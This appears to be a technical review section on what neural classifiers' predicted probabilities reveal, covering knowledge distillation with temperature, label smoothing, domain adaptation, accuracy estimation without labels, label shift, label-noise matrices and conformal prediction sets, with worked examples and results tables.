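Temperature scaling can recover which classes resemble each other only if the logits of the wrong classes still differ meaningfully. One way to test this is knowledge distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). If students learn things from the teacher's near-zero probabilities that they could not have learned from the labels, those probabilities must contain information.

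### Why distillation raises the temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and usual form. They note that a network may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that this chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A network trained on handwritten digits might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities distinguish the 2s that look like 3s from the 2s that look like 7s.

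The trouble is that cross-entropy almost ignores them. The derivative for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so a student that gives no probability at all to 3 gets a correction of only 10⁻⁶. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both networks by the same temperature T during training. This takes the T-th root of every ratio between two probabilities:

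| Temperature | Probability of 3 relative to 2 | Probability of 7 relative to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.0056 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1. Temperature scaling is meant to calibrate probabilities, whereas here the softened probabilities only have to be large enough to affect the student.

At very high temperatures, distillation is equivalent to matching the logits themselves, and the most negative ones count as much as the rest. Ordinary training hardly constrains those very negative logits, so they could be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but students with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a very small network gains from ignoring the most negative logits.

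Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments are good evidence that the small probabilities contain information. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they raised the constant added to its logit for 3. They chose that constant using the test set, so the second figure is slightly optimistic. Everything the smaller network learned about 3s came from the probabilities that the large network had given to 3 on images of other digits.

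"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" computes the covariance matrix of the predictions of a photograph classifier with 15,000 classes. This matrix is the class-correlation matrix minus the products of the average class probabilities. Grouping its similar columns, which required no labels, put suspension bridges with viaducts and the Toyota Corolla with the Opel Astra.

### How confidence reduces the weight on similarity

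Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, split the distillation loss into a part about the labelled class and a part about all the others. Let p be the teacher's probabilities, q the student's, and y the labelled class, which they call the target. The loss is

KL(p‖q) = p_y log(p_y / q_y) + Σ_{k≠y} p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Now write each of the teacher's other probabilities as p_k = (1 − p_y) r_k, where r_k is class k's share of what the target leaves over. Write the student's as q_k = (1 − q_y) s_k. The logarithm in the sum then splits in two:

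log(p_k / q_k) = log((1 − p_y) / (1 − q_y)) + log(r_k / s_k)

The shares r_k sum to one, so collecting the terms gives

KL(p‖q) = KL(b_p‖b_q) + (1 − p_y) KL(r‖s)

where b_p = (p_y, 1 − p_y) and b_q = (q_y, 1 − q_y). The first term compares how much probability the two networks give to the target. The second compares how they divide the rest, which is where the class similarities are, and its weight is 1 − p_y. If the teacher gives the target 0.99, the weight is 0.01. For the dusk photograph, to which the overconfident network gives a car probability of 0.956, the weight is 0.044.

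These weights apply at a temperature of 1. At higher temperatures, p_y is the softened probability, so the weight is larger. For example, with 100 classes, a target probability of 0.99 and a temperature of 4, the weight is 0.24 if a single wrong class has all the remaining probability and 0.91 if all 99 share it equally. Raising the temperature therefore already undoes much of the suppression, but the weight still depends on the teacher's confidence in each image.

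Zhao and colleagues tested the two terms on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet teacher that was 79.42% accurate and a much smaller ResNet as the student:

| Distillation loss added to ordinary cross-entropy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 72.50% |
| target term only | 68.63% |
| both terms, similarity weighted by 1 − p_y | 73.63% |
| similarity term only, weight 1 | 74.26% |
| both terms, similarity weight 1 | 74.79% |
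| both terms, similarity weight 8 | 76.32% |

The similarity term alone did better than ordinary distillation in three of the four pairs of networks that Zhao and colleagues tested. The target term alone was harmful or nearly useless, but it added 1.51 percentage points in a run that also used the similarity term and heavily altered training images. Zhao and colleagues think the target term transmits how difficult each image is, which helps the student little when the training set is easy to fit.

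Zhao and colleagues also sorted the training images by the teacher's confidence and applied the similarity term to only half of them. The more confident half gave 74.23% and the less confident half 73.96%, compared with 74.26% for all the images. They conclude that confident predictions contain richer knowledge. The 0.27-point gap between the halves is too small to establish that. But the result does show that even the teacher's most confident outputs contain useful similarities, since the more confident half alone produced nearly the whole gain over the 72.50% baseline.

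*Triage knowledge distillation for speaker verification* (2026) refines the split by dividing the wrong classes into a small group to which the teacher gives relatively high probability and a large background group. The method shrinks the first group as training goes on.

A confident teacher can also be wrong. Some methods correct its mistakes by swapping the probabilities of the predicted and true classes, or by increasing that of the true class. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* that these corrections damage the similarities between classes. In their example, a teacher mistakes a lion for a forest, and either correction separates lion from tiger, which should stay close together. Their method leaves out the true class and every class the teacher ranks above it, and trains the student to match the teacher's relative probabilities for the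 remaining classes. It also trains the student to give the true class as much probability as the teacher gave its first choice.

This method reached 76.64% on the same pair of networks, compared with 73.46% for swapping. When the teacher is always right, it is equivalent to the method of Zhao and colleagues, who note that networks can reach 100% accuracy on CIFAR-100's training images. That probably explains why their method scored nearly the same, at 76.32%.

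*Enhanced Knowledge Distillation for Detection Transformer via Teacher Prediction Refinement* (2026) changes only the teacher's target logit and then uses the split loss. This multiplies all the other probabilities by the same factor, so the shares r_k don't change.

### Adapting the teacher to the student

In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues made a stronger claim, that overconfident teachers lose the correlations between classes because their class-correlation matrices become nearly diagonal. The proposed remedy, adaptive reciprocal distillation, has three stages:

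1. Train a student by ordinary distillation.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher for another 40 epochs, using the labels and a penalty on the squared difference between the two networks' class-correlation matrices.
3. Distil from the adapted teacher into the student, with the same penalty on the difference between the matrices.

They measured what each part contributes, using the same two types of network as before on CIFAR-100:

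| Training | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary distillation | 73.33% |
| matching matrices, original teacher | 76.24% |
| adapted teacher, without matching matrices in stage 3 | 76.15% |
| all three stages | 77.29% |

Matching the matrices without adapting the teacher gives 2.91 of the 3.96 points gained, and adapting the teacher adds the other 1.05. The methods of Zhao and Sun also reach about 76.5% with an unmodified teacher. So most of the useful information was already in the original teacher's outputs, and ordinary distillation gave it too little weight. The comparison doesn't include a student given a second round of ordinary distillation, so extra training may account for part of the gain in the last three rows.

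Jiang and colleagues argue intuitively that adaptation works because the adapted teacher's outputs have higher entropy and so can share more information with the student. But higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more information about similarity. A teacher that gave every class the same probability on every image would have the highest possible entropy and teach the student nothing. The new information more likely comes from the student's own mistakes, since a small network can't memorise its training images so easily, and the classes it confuses may really be alike.

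They also argue that raising the temperature can't achieve the same effect as adaptation. In their example, three wrong classes have probabilities of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06, which a higher temperature changes to 0.208, 0.208 and 0.201. Adaptation instead gives one of the classes, frog, a probability of 0.15, clearly below those of cat and bird.

The arithmetic is about right for a temperature of 4, if the remaining 0.80 belongs to the top class, and the ratio of 7 to 6 does shrink to about 1.04. But the teacher in the example is not very confident and hardly distinguishes the three classes to begin with. An overconfident teacher instead produces ratios that are too large. In Hinton and colleagues' example, the digit 3 is a thousand times as probable as a 7, and at a temperature of 4 it is still 5.6 times as probable.

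Jiang and colleagues are right that changing the temperature can't separate tied classes or correct a teacher's wrong similarities. The example gives no way to judge whether frog should be at 0.15. All their experiments used a temperature of 4, so they don't show how much of the gain a better temperature could have achieved.

### How similarity disappears from the logits

None of these methods would help if the teacher's logits for the wrong classes were all equal, and long training gradually evens them out by always lowering the highest one fastest. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, so with the label car, training pushes the dusk photograph's truck logit down 125 times as hard as its dog logit.

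In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues long after a network has classified every training image correctly, and called it neural collapse. The features entering the last layer become nearly the same for all images of a class. The averages for different classes also become equally spaced, and each class's last-layer weights line up with its average. If the collapse were complete, a car image with a logit of s for car would have a logit of −s/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes, so truck and dog would have equal probabilities at every temperature.

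Real networks approach complete collapse without reaching it, and new images don't fall exactly on the class averages. The success of distillation is evidence that ordinary teachers are some way from complete collapse, even on their training images.

Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence, aims directly at such a tie. It replaces the one-hot label y with

(1 − α) y_k + α / K

where α is a small number such as 0.1. With three classes, the label car becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The loss is then lowest when car's logit is 3.33 above the others, which limits overconfidence. But truck and dog have the same target, so a network that fits its training labels perfectly gives them the same logit.

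*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) shows that label smoothing can lower a network's expected calibration error (ECE) while removing most of the information about class similarity. On CIFAR-100, smoothing reduced a ResNet's ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%, about as much as a temperature of 1.9 did. The paper also plots the last-layer features of images from three ImageNet classes, two kinds of poodle and a fish called a tench. Without smoothing, the classes formed broad clusters, and some poodles lay nearer to the tench than others did. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and these differences between poodles almost disappeared.

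Smoothing also makes confidence a worse guide to which predictions to trust. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, traced this to the derivative of the loss. Smoothing adds α(y_k − 1/K) to the derivative for class k. This term pushes the top class's logit down by nearly α if that class is correct, and up very slightly if it is wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the network is right, which makes right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. When Xia and colleagues allowed at most 1% error among the accepted predictions on ImageNet, their smoothed networks could accept almost none. Normalising the logits afterwards largely fixed the problem.

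### Does label smoothing spoil a teacher?

Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing can make a network more accurate but a worse teacher for a student network trained on its output probabilities. A digit classifier trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. With smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but its student had an error of 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

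Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, found that a ResNet-50 teacher trained with label smoothing produced a student with 71.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.4% from an unsmoothed teacher. They averaged the teacher's outputs over all images of each class and found that smoothing preserved the relations between classes. They accept that smoothing makes the teacher treat images of the same class more alike, but argue that this helps by moving similar classes, such as two kinds of poodle, further apart.

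The two findings partly concern different things. A teacher's average probabilities for each class are enough to show which classes are alike, but estimating the label distribution of a particular image also requires how its predictions differ between images of the same class. A teacher that has lost most of these differences among car photographs can still give trucks more probability than dogs on the average car photograph.

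Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attribute the disagreement to temperature, since Shen and colleagues had used a temperature of 1. These are their results for a ResNet-18 student on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Temperature | Student of unsmoothed teacher | Student of smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.17% | 80.95% |
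| 2 | 80.81% | 80.43% |
| 3 | 80.79% | 78.20% |

They explain that a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the few most similar classes, which draws the student's features for those classes together and cancels the extra separation that smoothing had created. For standard poodles, their smoothed teacher still gave more probability to other poodles than to unrelated classes, so smoothing had not completely erased the similarities.

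A simpler effect probably contributes too. If a teacher fitted smoothed labels perfectly, with α = 0.1 and 200 classes, it would give the target class a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.18 at 2 and 0.06 at 3. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, the similarity term would have a weight of 0.82 at a temperature of 2 and 0.94 at 3. Nearly all of the distillation loss would concern differences between logits that smoothing had made almost equal, and much of the remaining difference could be noise.

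The advice to use a temperature of 1 with a smoothed teacher fits nearly all of these experiments. The claim that smoothed teachers are worse at higher temperatures is less general. With a ResNet-50 student on ImageNet, the smoothed teacher was slightly better at a temperature of 3, by 75.8% to 75.4%. In English-to-German translation, it was better at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3.

### Smoothing that follows class similarity

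In *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, Liu and JaJa (2020) divide the smoothing probability α unequally among the wrong classes, giving more to those nearest the labelled class. The label for a dolphin image, for example, gives more probability to seal than to rose. Class k's share is proportional to exp(−β d(y, k)), where d(y, k) is its distance from the labelled class y, and a larger β gives nearer classes more of α. They tried distances between the images' pixels, between compressed versions of the images, and between word embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of the class names.

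They measured calibration error over every class's probability as well as the top one's. These are their figures for ResNets, in percent and apparently summed over the classes:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| one-hot labels | 50.07 | 58.01 |
| one-hot labels, then one temperature | 3.13 | 9.94 |
| uniform smoothing | 3.80 | 10.92 |
| smoothing by pixel distance | 5.06 | 5.78 |
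| smoothing by word embeddings | 2.47 | 2.12 |

Word embeddings did best on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, pixel distance did worse than treating all wrong classes alike, so a poor measure of similarity can be worse than none. The method also makes the class-correlation matrix weaker evidence of what the network learned from the images. If a network trained this way gives trucks a fair amount of probability on car photographs, that may only reflect the word embeddings.

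*Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2020) takes the similarities from the network itself. The method pairs each training image with another that has the same label, and uses the network's current prediction for the second image as an additional soft label for the first. On CIFAR-100, this reduced a ResNet's error from 24.7% to 22.0%, compared with 22.7% for uniform smoothing. On the bird photographs, it reduced the error from 46.0% to 33.3%, compared with 43.0% for uniform smoothing.

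Both methods set their soft labels by class. Liu and JaJa give every car photograph the same label, and Yun and colleagues make the predictions for all car photographs more alike. Either method could teach a network that cars in general resemble trucks, but neither gives the dusk photograph a more uncertain label than a photograph of a car in full daylight.

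## Uses of predicted probabilities on unlabelled data

Most images have no labels, but a network still returns probabilities for them. Researchers use these probabilities to adapt a classifier to new kinds of images, estimate its accuracy on those images, and estimate how common each class has become. They also use them to estimate how often one class is mislabelled as another and to produce short lists of plausible labels. Each use relies on a different quantity calculated from the probabilities, so the same overconfidence can ruin one use and hardly affect another.

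### Adapting a classifier to a new domain

Domain adaptation starts with labelled examples of one kind, such as computer-drawn vehicles, and unlabelled examples of another, such as street photographs. When Jin and colleagues trained a network only on the labelled kind, it mistook more than a quarter of the cars in the new images for trucks. Their method, Minimum Class Confusion, adds a second loss, which they compute from the class-correlation matrix of the unlabelled images. For each batch of B images it works as follows:

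1. Divide the logits by a temperature T and apply the softmax.
2. Compute the entropy H_i of each output and give the image the weight w_i = B (1 + exp(−H_i)) / Σ_j (1 + exp(−H_j)), so that more certain predictions count for more.
3. Add up the weighted products C_ab = Σ_i w_i p_a(x_i) p_b(x_i).
4. Divide each row of C by its sum, and average the off-diagonal shares over the K rows.

The result is

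loss = (1/K) Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} C_ab / Σ_c C_ac

Without the weights and the division by rows, this would be the off-diagonal mass multiplied by a constant.

The loss uses a temperature because confident outputs would otherwise have very little influence on training. An image with two plausible classes and a top probability of p adds 2p(1 − p) to the off-diagonal sum. The slope of this term with respect to the gap between the two logits has size 2p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is 0.019 at p = 0.99. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 lowers p to 0.86 and raises the slope with respect to the original gap to 0.069, so the image has about three and a half times as much influence.

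Jin and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| labelled images only | 76.1% |
| with class correlation | 85.9% |
| with temperature added | 87.2% |
| with entropy weights added | 88.4% |
| complete loss, with rows normalised | 89.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the plain matrix, at T = 1. The temperature adds 1.3 points on average, but its effect varies across the six pairs of sources. It raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.0% on one pair and lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.9% on another.

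Jin and colleagues normalise the rows because a batch may contain very few images of some classes. Normalising also prevents the network from lowering the loss by calling every image a car, which would otherwise bring the off-diagonal mass to zero. If every image gets the same output p, row a of the normalised matrix has p_a on its diagonal, so the loss is 1 − 1/K whatever p is. Plain entropy minimisation has no such protection, and on VisDA-2017, a larger set with 12 classes, it reached only 57.0%, compared with 78.8% for Minimum Class Confusion and 52.4% without adaptation.

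The loss pushes each prediction towards its most probable class, so it reinforces the network's errors. Confident errors, such as the lamp mistaken for a bike, do little harm because they barely affect the matrix. The entropy weights increase their effect, since they give more weight to confident predictions, right or wrong. The lamp got a weight of 0.470, compared with 0.340 for the image split between calculator and phone, but its confusion value rose only from 0.011 to 0.016. The temperature makes the push stronger on confident errors too.

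After adaptation on VisDA-2017, the network still got 63% of the trucks wrong, and the matrix would not show the confident errors among these. The loss also assumes that every image has one right class, so it would push the network towards a confident prediction even for an ambiguous photograph. An adapted network's matrix is therefore a poor estimate of label uncertainty, even if the original network was well calibrated.

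Correcting the probabilities after adaptation is hard because the new images have no labels to fit a temperature on. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) finds that existing methods for this often fail when the two domains are far apart. Penso's alternative estimates accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the old ones and the measured difference between the domains, then calibrates the confidence to that estimate. Errors in the estimate therefore limit how good the calibration can be.

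### Judging accuracy without labels

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, use the class-correlation matrix M to pick the best of many classifiers on images without labels. Their score, SoftmaxCorr, is the cosine similarity between M and a reference matrix R:

score = Σ_ab M_ab R_ab / (‖M‖ ‖R‖)

R has the class frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The true frequencies are unknown, so Tu and colleagues estimate them by averaging the predictions of a separate model trained on images and text. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when every prediction is certain and each class is predicted as often as its frequency in R. With ten equally common classes, a network scores 0.32 if it is certain that every image is a car, or if it gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image.

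Across 173 ImageNet classifiers and 89 models trained on images and text, SoftmaxCorr ranked models in nearly the same order as their real accuracy did. Its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.949 over six altered versions of ImageNet, compared with 0.810 for average confidence and 0.627 for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. A method that counts predictions below a confidence threshold did almost as well, at 0.942, but it needs labelled data to set the threshold. The advantage of SoftmaxCorr was much larger on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, where the correlation was 0.931 for SoftmaxCorr, 0.219 for the threshold method and 0.051 for average confidence.

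Balance matters as well as confidence. On one set of drawings and photographs, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.412 for the sum of M's diagonal, 0.139 for the distance of the diagonal from the expected class frequencies, and 0.740 for the full score. The full score did not do well on slides of possible tumours from a new hospital, where its correlation was 0.420, though every other method did worse. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models there rely on features unrelated to tumours.

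A score that rewards confidence can still rank overconfident networks, because ranking needs only that more accurate models tend to be more confident, and a similar excess of confidence in every model doesn't change their order. However, the score of a single model is not a reliable measure of its accuracy. In the earlier collection, half the images are 0.7 car and 0.3 truck, and the other half are the reverse. A network that reports these probabilities scores 0.81. If it cubes and renormalises them, it scores 0.99, but its predicted classes are the same and its accuracy is still 70%. A network that confidently swapped all cars and trucks would score 1 and have an accuracy of zero.

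A ranking can therefore be wrong when the candidates were trained or calibrated in ways that affect their confidence differently. Label smoothing or a fitted temperature would lower a model's score without reducing its accuracy. For a single model tested on many damaged versions of ImageNet, however, Tu and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between score and accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95. Estimating accuracy from the score would still require labelled test sets to fit that line.

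The rate at which two networks disagree gives an estimate of their error rate. Jiang and colleagues (2021) show why with two classes. On any image that a fraction q of training runs would classify as a car, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If these fractions are calibrated, a fraction q of all such images really are cars, and a run misclassifies those with probability 1 − q. It misclassifies the remaining fraction, 1 − q, with probability q. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), which equals the disagreement rate.

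The two rates need not agree on any particular image, and in practice they don't. Many images have more disagreement than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the differences cancel over the whole set. When the shares are imperfectly calibrated, the gap between the two rates is at most a calibration error summed over all classes. For ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the figures were:

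| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 4.4 points |
| starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 9.8 points |
| order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 10.1 points |

Runs that share their training images make some of the same mistakes, so their disagreement understates the error.

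The theorem also applies to a single network if two labels drawn at random from its output probabilities replace the predictions from two training runs. If the network is overconfident, the estimate is then too low. For the dusk photograph, it would be 8%, while the real figure is 32%. Training a second network avoids relying on the first one's confidence, because the estimate then uses only the predicted classes.

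Estimating error from disagreement between networks still relies on calibrated shares, which networks may not give on new kinds of image. Jiang and colleagues tested this with seven classes of object shown in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error on most pairs of styles, but not when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal point out that disagreement mixes ambiguity in the images with uncertainty from gaps in what the networks learned. This uncertainty is usually small on familiar images but may be large on unfamiliar ones. The networks may also share these gaps, in which case they would give the same wrong answer.

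### Estimating changed class frequencies

A classifier trained when trucks were rare may have to work in a city where they are common. If the trucks themselves look the same as before, only the class frequencies have changed, which statisticians call label shift. The predicted probabilities can then reveal the new frequencies. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, revived a procedure from 2002 that repeats two steps. Let π_k be the old frequency of class k and q_k the current guess at the new one. The first step adjusts every prediction to the guess:

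p′_k(x) = (q_k / π_k) p_k(x) / Σ_j (q_j / π_j) p_j(x)

The second step replaces each q_k with the average of p′_k(x) over the new images. Repeating the steps from q = π leads to the frequencies that make the new images most likely. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood has a single peak, so the procedure can't converge to a worse answer.

Overconfidence makes the procedure underestimate the change in class proportions. Suppose cars and trucks were equally common in training, and the classifier can tell only whether a vehicle looks like a car or a truck, which matches its true class 80% of the time for both classes. The correct outputs are (0.8, 0.2) for vehicles that look like cars and (0.2, 0.8) for those that look like trucks. In the new city 90% of the vehicles are cars, so 74% look like cars. With correct probabilities, the estimated share of cars rises from 0.5 to 0.644,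 then to 0.731, and eventually to 0.9. If the network instead outputs these probabilities cubed and renormalised, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.985 and 0.015, and the estimate stops at 0.748. The factor q_k / π_k hardly changes near-certain predictions, so the procedure does little more than count the predicted classes.

Alexandari and colleagues changed the class frequencies of test sets, then measured the squared error of the estimated ratios q_k / π_k and how much accuracy improved when they adjusted the predictions with these ratios. For the retina images, which have five grades of disease, they reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%.

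| Correction applied first | CIFAR-10, error of ratios | CIFAR-100, error of ratios | CIFAR-100, accuracy gain | Retina images, accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 14.2 points | 2.2 points |
| one temperature | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 24.9 points | 2.7 points |
| temperature and class offsets | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 24.3 points | 4.6 points |
| vector scaling | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 24.5 points | 4.6 points |

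On CIFAR-100, where the uncorrected ECE was 20%, a single temperature removed most of the damage. On CIFAR-10 it hardly improved the ratios, even though it cut the ECE from 2.7% to 1.0%. Adding an offset for each class cut the error in the ratios to about a thirtieth. The log loss was a better guide to this error than the ECE, falling only from 0.299 to 0.292 with the temperature but to 0.272 with the offsets. Better ratios did not always improve accuracy much. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy gain was 5.3 points with no correction and about 5.8 with the best one.

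The offsets matter because dividing logits by a temperature can change a class's average probability, so that it no longer matches the class's real frequency even on data like the training set. If π_k comes from counted labels, the procedure treats this mismatch as a change in class frequencies and keeps amplifying it. On the retina images, with a single temperature and π from labels, accuracy fell by 65 points. With π_k set to the average prediction on held-out images, accuracy instead rose by 2.7 points, as shown in the table. With fitted offsets, both ways of setting π_k give the same result, because the offsets make each class's average probability match its frequency, as the last layer's constants do in training.

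The error-table approach avoids the problem by measuring the network's mistakes on labelled data. In the example, 80% of cars and 20% of trucks in the held-out data would look like cars. The new share of cars, q, must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.74, which gives q = 0.9 however confident the network is. On CIFAR-10 without any correction, the best version of this approach had a squared error of 0.0009, about a ninth of the repeated procedure's. After Alexandari and colleagues added class offsets, the repeated procedure did better on CIFAR-10, but not in every CIFAR-100 test. The error-table approach is safer for engineers who can't fit offsets reliably.

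### Finding which labels turn into which

Many training sets contain wrong labels, and some mistakes are more common than others. In a noise matrix N, the entry N_ab is the probability that an input whose true class is a carries the label b. With a good estimate of N, an engineer can train a classifier on the mislabelled data and still recover the right probabilities.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes how to estimate N from a network trained on the noisy labels. The method uses anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. If A_a is the set of anchor points for class a, then

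N_ab = (1/|A_a|) Σ_{x∈A_a} p_b(x)

If an input is unmistakably a car, any probability of the label truck must come from labelling errors, so the network's output can be read as a row of N. When a small set of correctly labelled inputs is available, as in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021), the average can be taken over all of them instead. This version assumes that the noisy label does not depend on the true label for a given input.

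Estimating the rate of label errors requires calibrated probabilities more than any other use here, because the estimate comes directly from them. Suppose 20% of cars are mislabelled as trucks. For a clear photograph of a car, the correct probabilities for the labels car and truck are then (0.8, 0.2). A network that cubes these probabilities and renormalises them outputs (0.985, 0.015), which lowers the estimated error rate from 20% to 1.5% and would lead an engineer to conclude that the labels were nearly clean.

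*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) finds that overconfidence is also significantly worse when a network learns noisy labels than when it learns clean ones. A likely reason is that outputs near one are correct for clean labels on clear images but never for noisy labels. If 10% of trucks carry the label car, the probability of the label car should lie between 0.1 and 0.8 on every image, since each image's noisy label distribution is a mixture of the rows of N. No mixture can give 0.985, but a network that has memorised its labels regularly produces outputs outside this range.

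*Dual T* (2020) reduces the dependence on the probabilities. It introduces an intermediate class between the true class and the noisy label, which splits N into a product of two matrices that are easier to estimate, and it reports better classifiers as a result. Counting labels can also help by reducing this dependence. If a network recognises cars reliably, about 20% of the images it classifies as cars will carry the label truck, regardless of how confident it was.

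Even a perfect estimate of N may misrepresent the errors on individual images, because a single matrix gives every car the same chance of being mislabelled. An annotator is far more likely to mislabel a car at dusk than one in daylight. Anchor points make this worse, since they are the clearest images and probably have the fewest errors. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built 90 test settings in which the errors depend on the input. They blurred, darkened or otherwise damaged the inputs and had a pool of classifiers label the results. A low-contrast dog, for instance, loses the details of its fur and snout and looks like a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed in ways that did not appear when unreliable labellers produced errors at a similar rate. The overall rate of wrong labels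 is therefore not enough to predict how well such a method will work.

Label noise also distorts temperature scaling. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, but 20% of the held-out labels are random draws from ten classes. The network will appear to be right only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the fitted temperature will make it underconfident. Penso finds that noisy labels harm calibration more than they harm training, and corrects for them with an estimated noise matrix. This correction can be circular, since the matrix may come from the probabilities that need correcting. An outside estimate of the noise, such as one from a second labelling of a few hundred inputs, would avoid this problem.

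### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels for each input and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, and n labelled examples that the network has not trained on. For 90% coverage with n = 999, the threshold is the 900th smallest of the scores that these examples' correct labels receive. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

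The guarantee holds for any network and any score. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 900. The probabilities don't have to be right for this to hold. An overconfident network gets a different threshold but the same coverage. The probabilities do affect how large the sets are and which inputs they fail on.

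Two scores are common. The threshold score is 1 − p_y, so the set contains every label above a certain probability. If the probabilities were exactly right, this score would give the smallest possible sets on average. The adaptive score adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to y, so the set grows until its total probability reaches the threshold. It is meant to make coverage more even between easy and hard inputs.

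Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found that calibrating probabilities with temperature scaling made adaptive sets larger. These are their averages for 90% coverage before and after scaling. The coverage gap is the average distance from 90% among the 5% of classes where coverage was furthest from it.

| Network and dataset | Score | Set size before | Set size after | Coverage gap before | Coverage gap after |
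|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | threshold | 1.95 | 1.92 | 23.1 points | 23.9 points |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | adaptive | 6.34 | 11.1 | 16.0 points | 13.8 points |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | threshold | 1.62 | 1.57 | 13.9 points | 12.9 points |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | adaptive | 5.31 | 9.14 | 12.6 points | 9.0 points |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | threshold | 0.91 | 0.91 | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
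| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | adaptive | 1.04 | 1.13 | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90%. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive sets grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same for half, and shrank slightly for the rest, so the growth was not due to a few extreme cases.

Dabah and Tirer prove that a higher temperature always lowers the threshold for adaptive sets, which by itself would make the sets smaller. But it also lowers the running totals, and it usually lowers them more on easy images than on the hard ones that determine the threshold. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the threshold comes from a hard image where ten classes have a probability of 0.094 each, for a total of 0.94. On an easy image, the top class has a probability of 0.95 and the other 99 share the rest equally, so the set has one label. At a temperature of 1.5, the total for the hard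 image's ten classes falls to 0.751, but the easy image's top probability falls to 0.606. Each of the easy image's other classes now has a probability of about 0.004, and it takes 37 of them to reach the new threshold, so the set grows from one label to 38.

The example exaggerates, because a real network would not spread the remainder so evenly, but it shows that the problem comes from the many small probabilities of implausible classes. A single temperature raises these along with the probabilities of plausible classes. A common variant of the adaptive score adds a penalty for labels far down the list, and it gave smaller sets both before and after scaling (2.88 and 4.96 on CIFAR-100).

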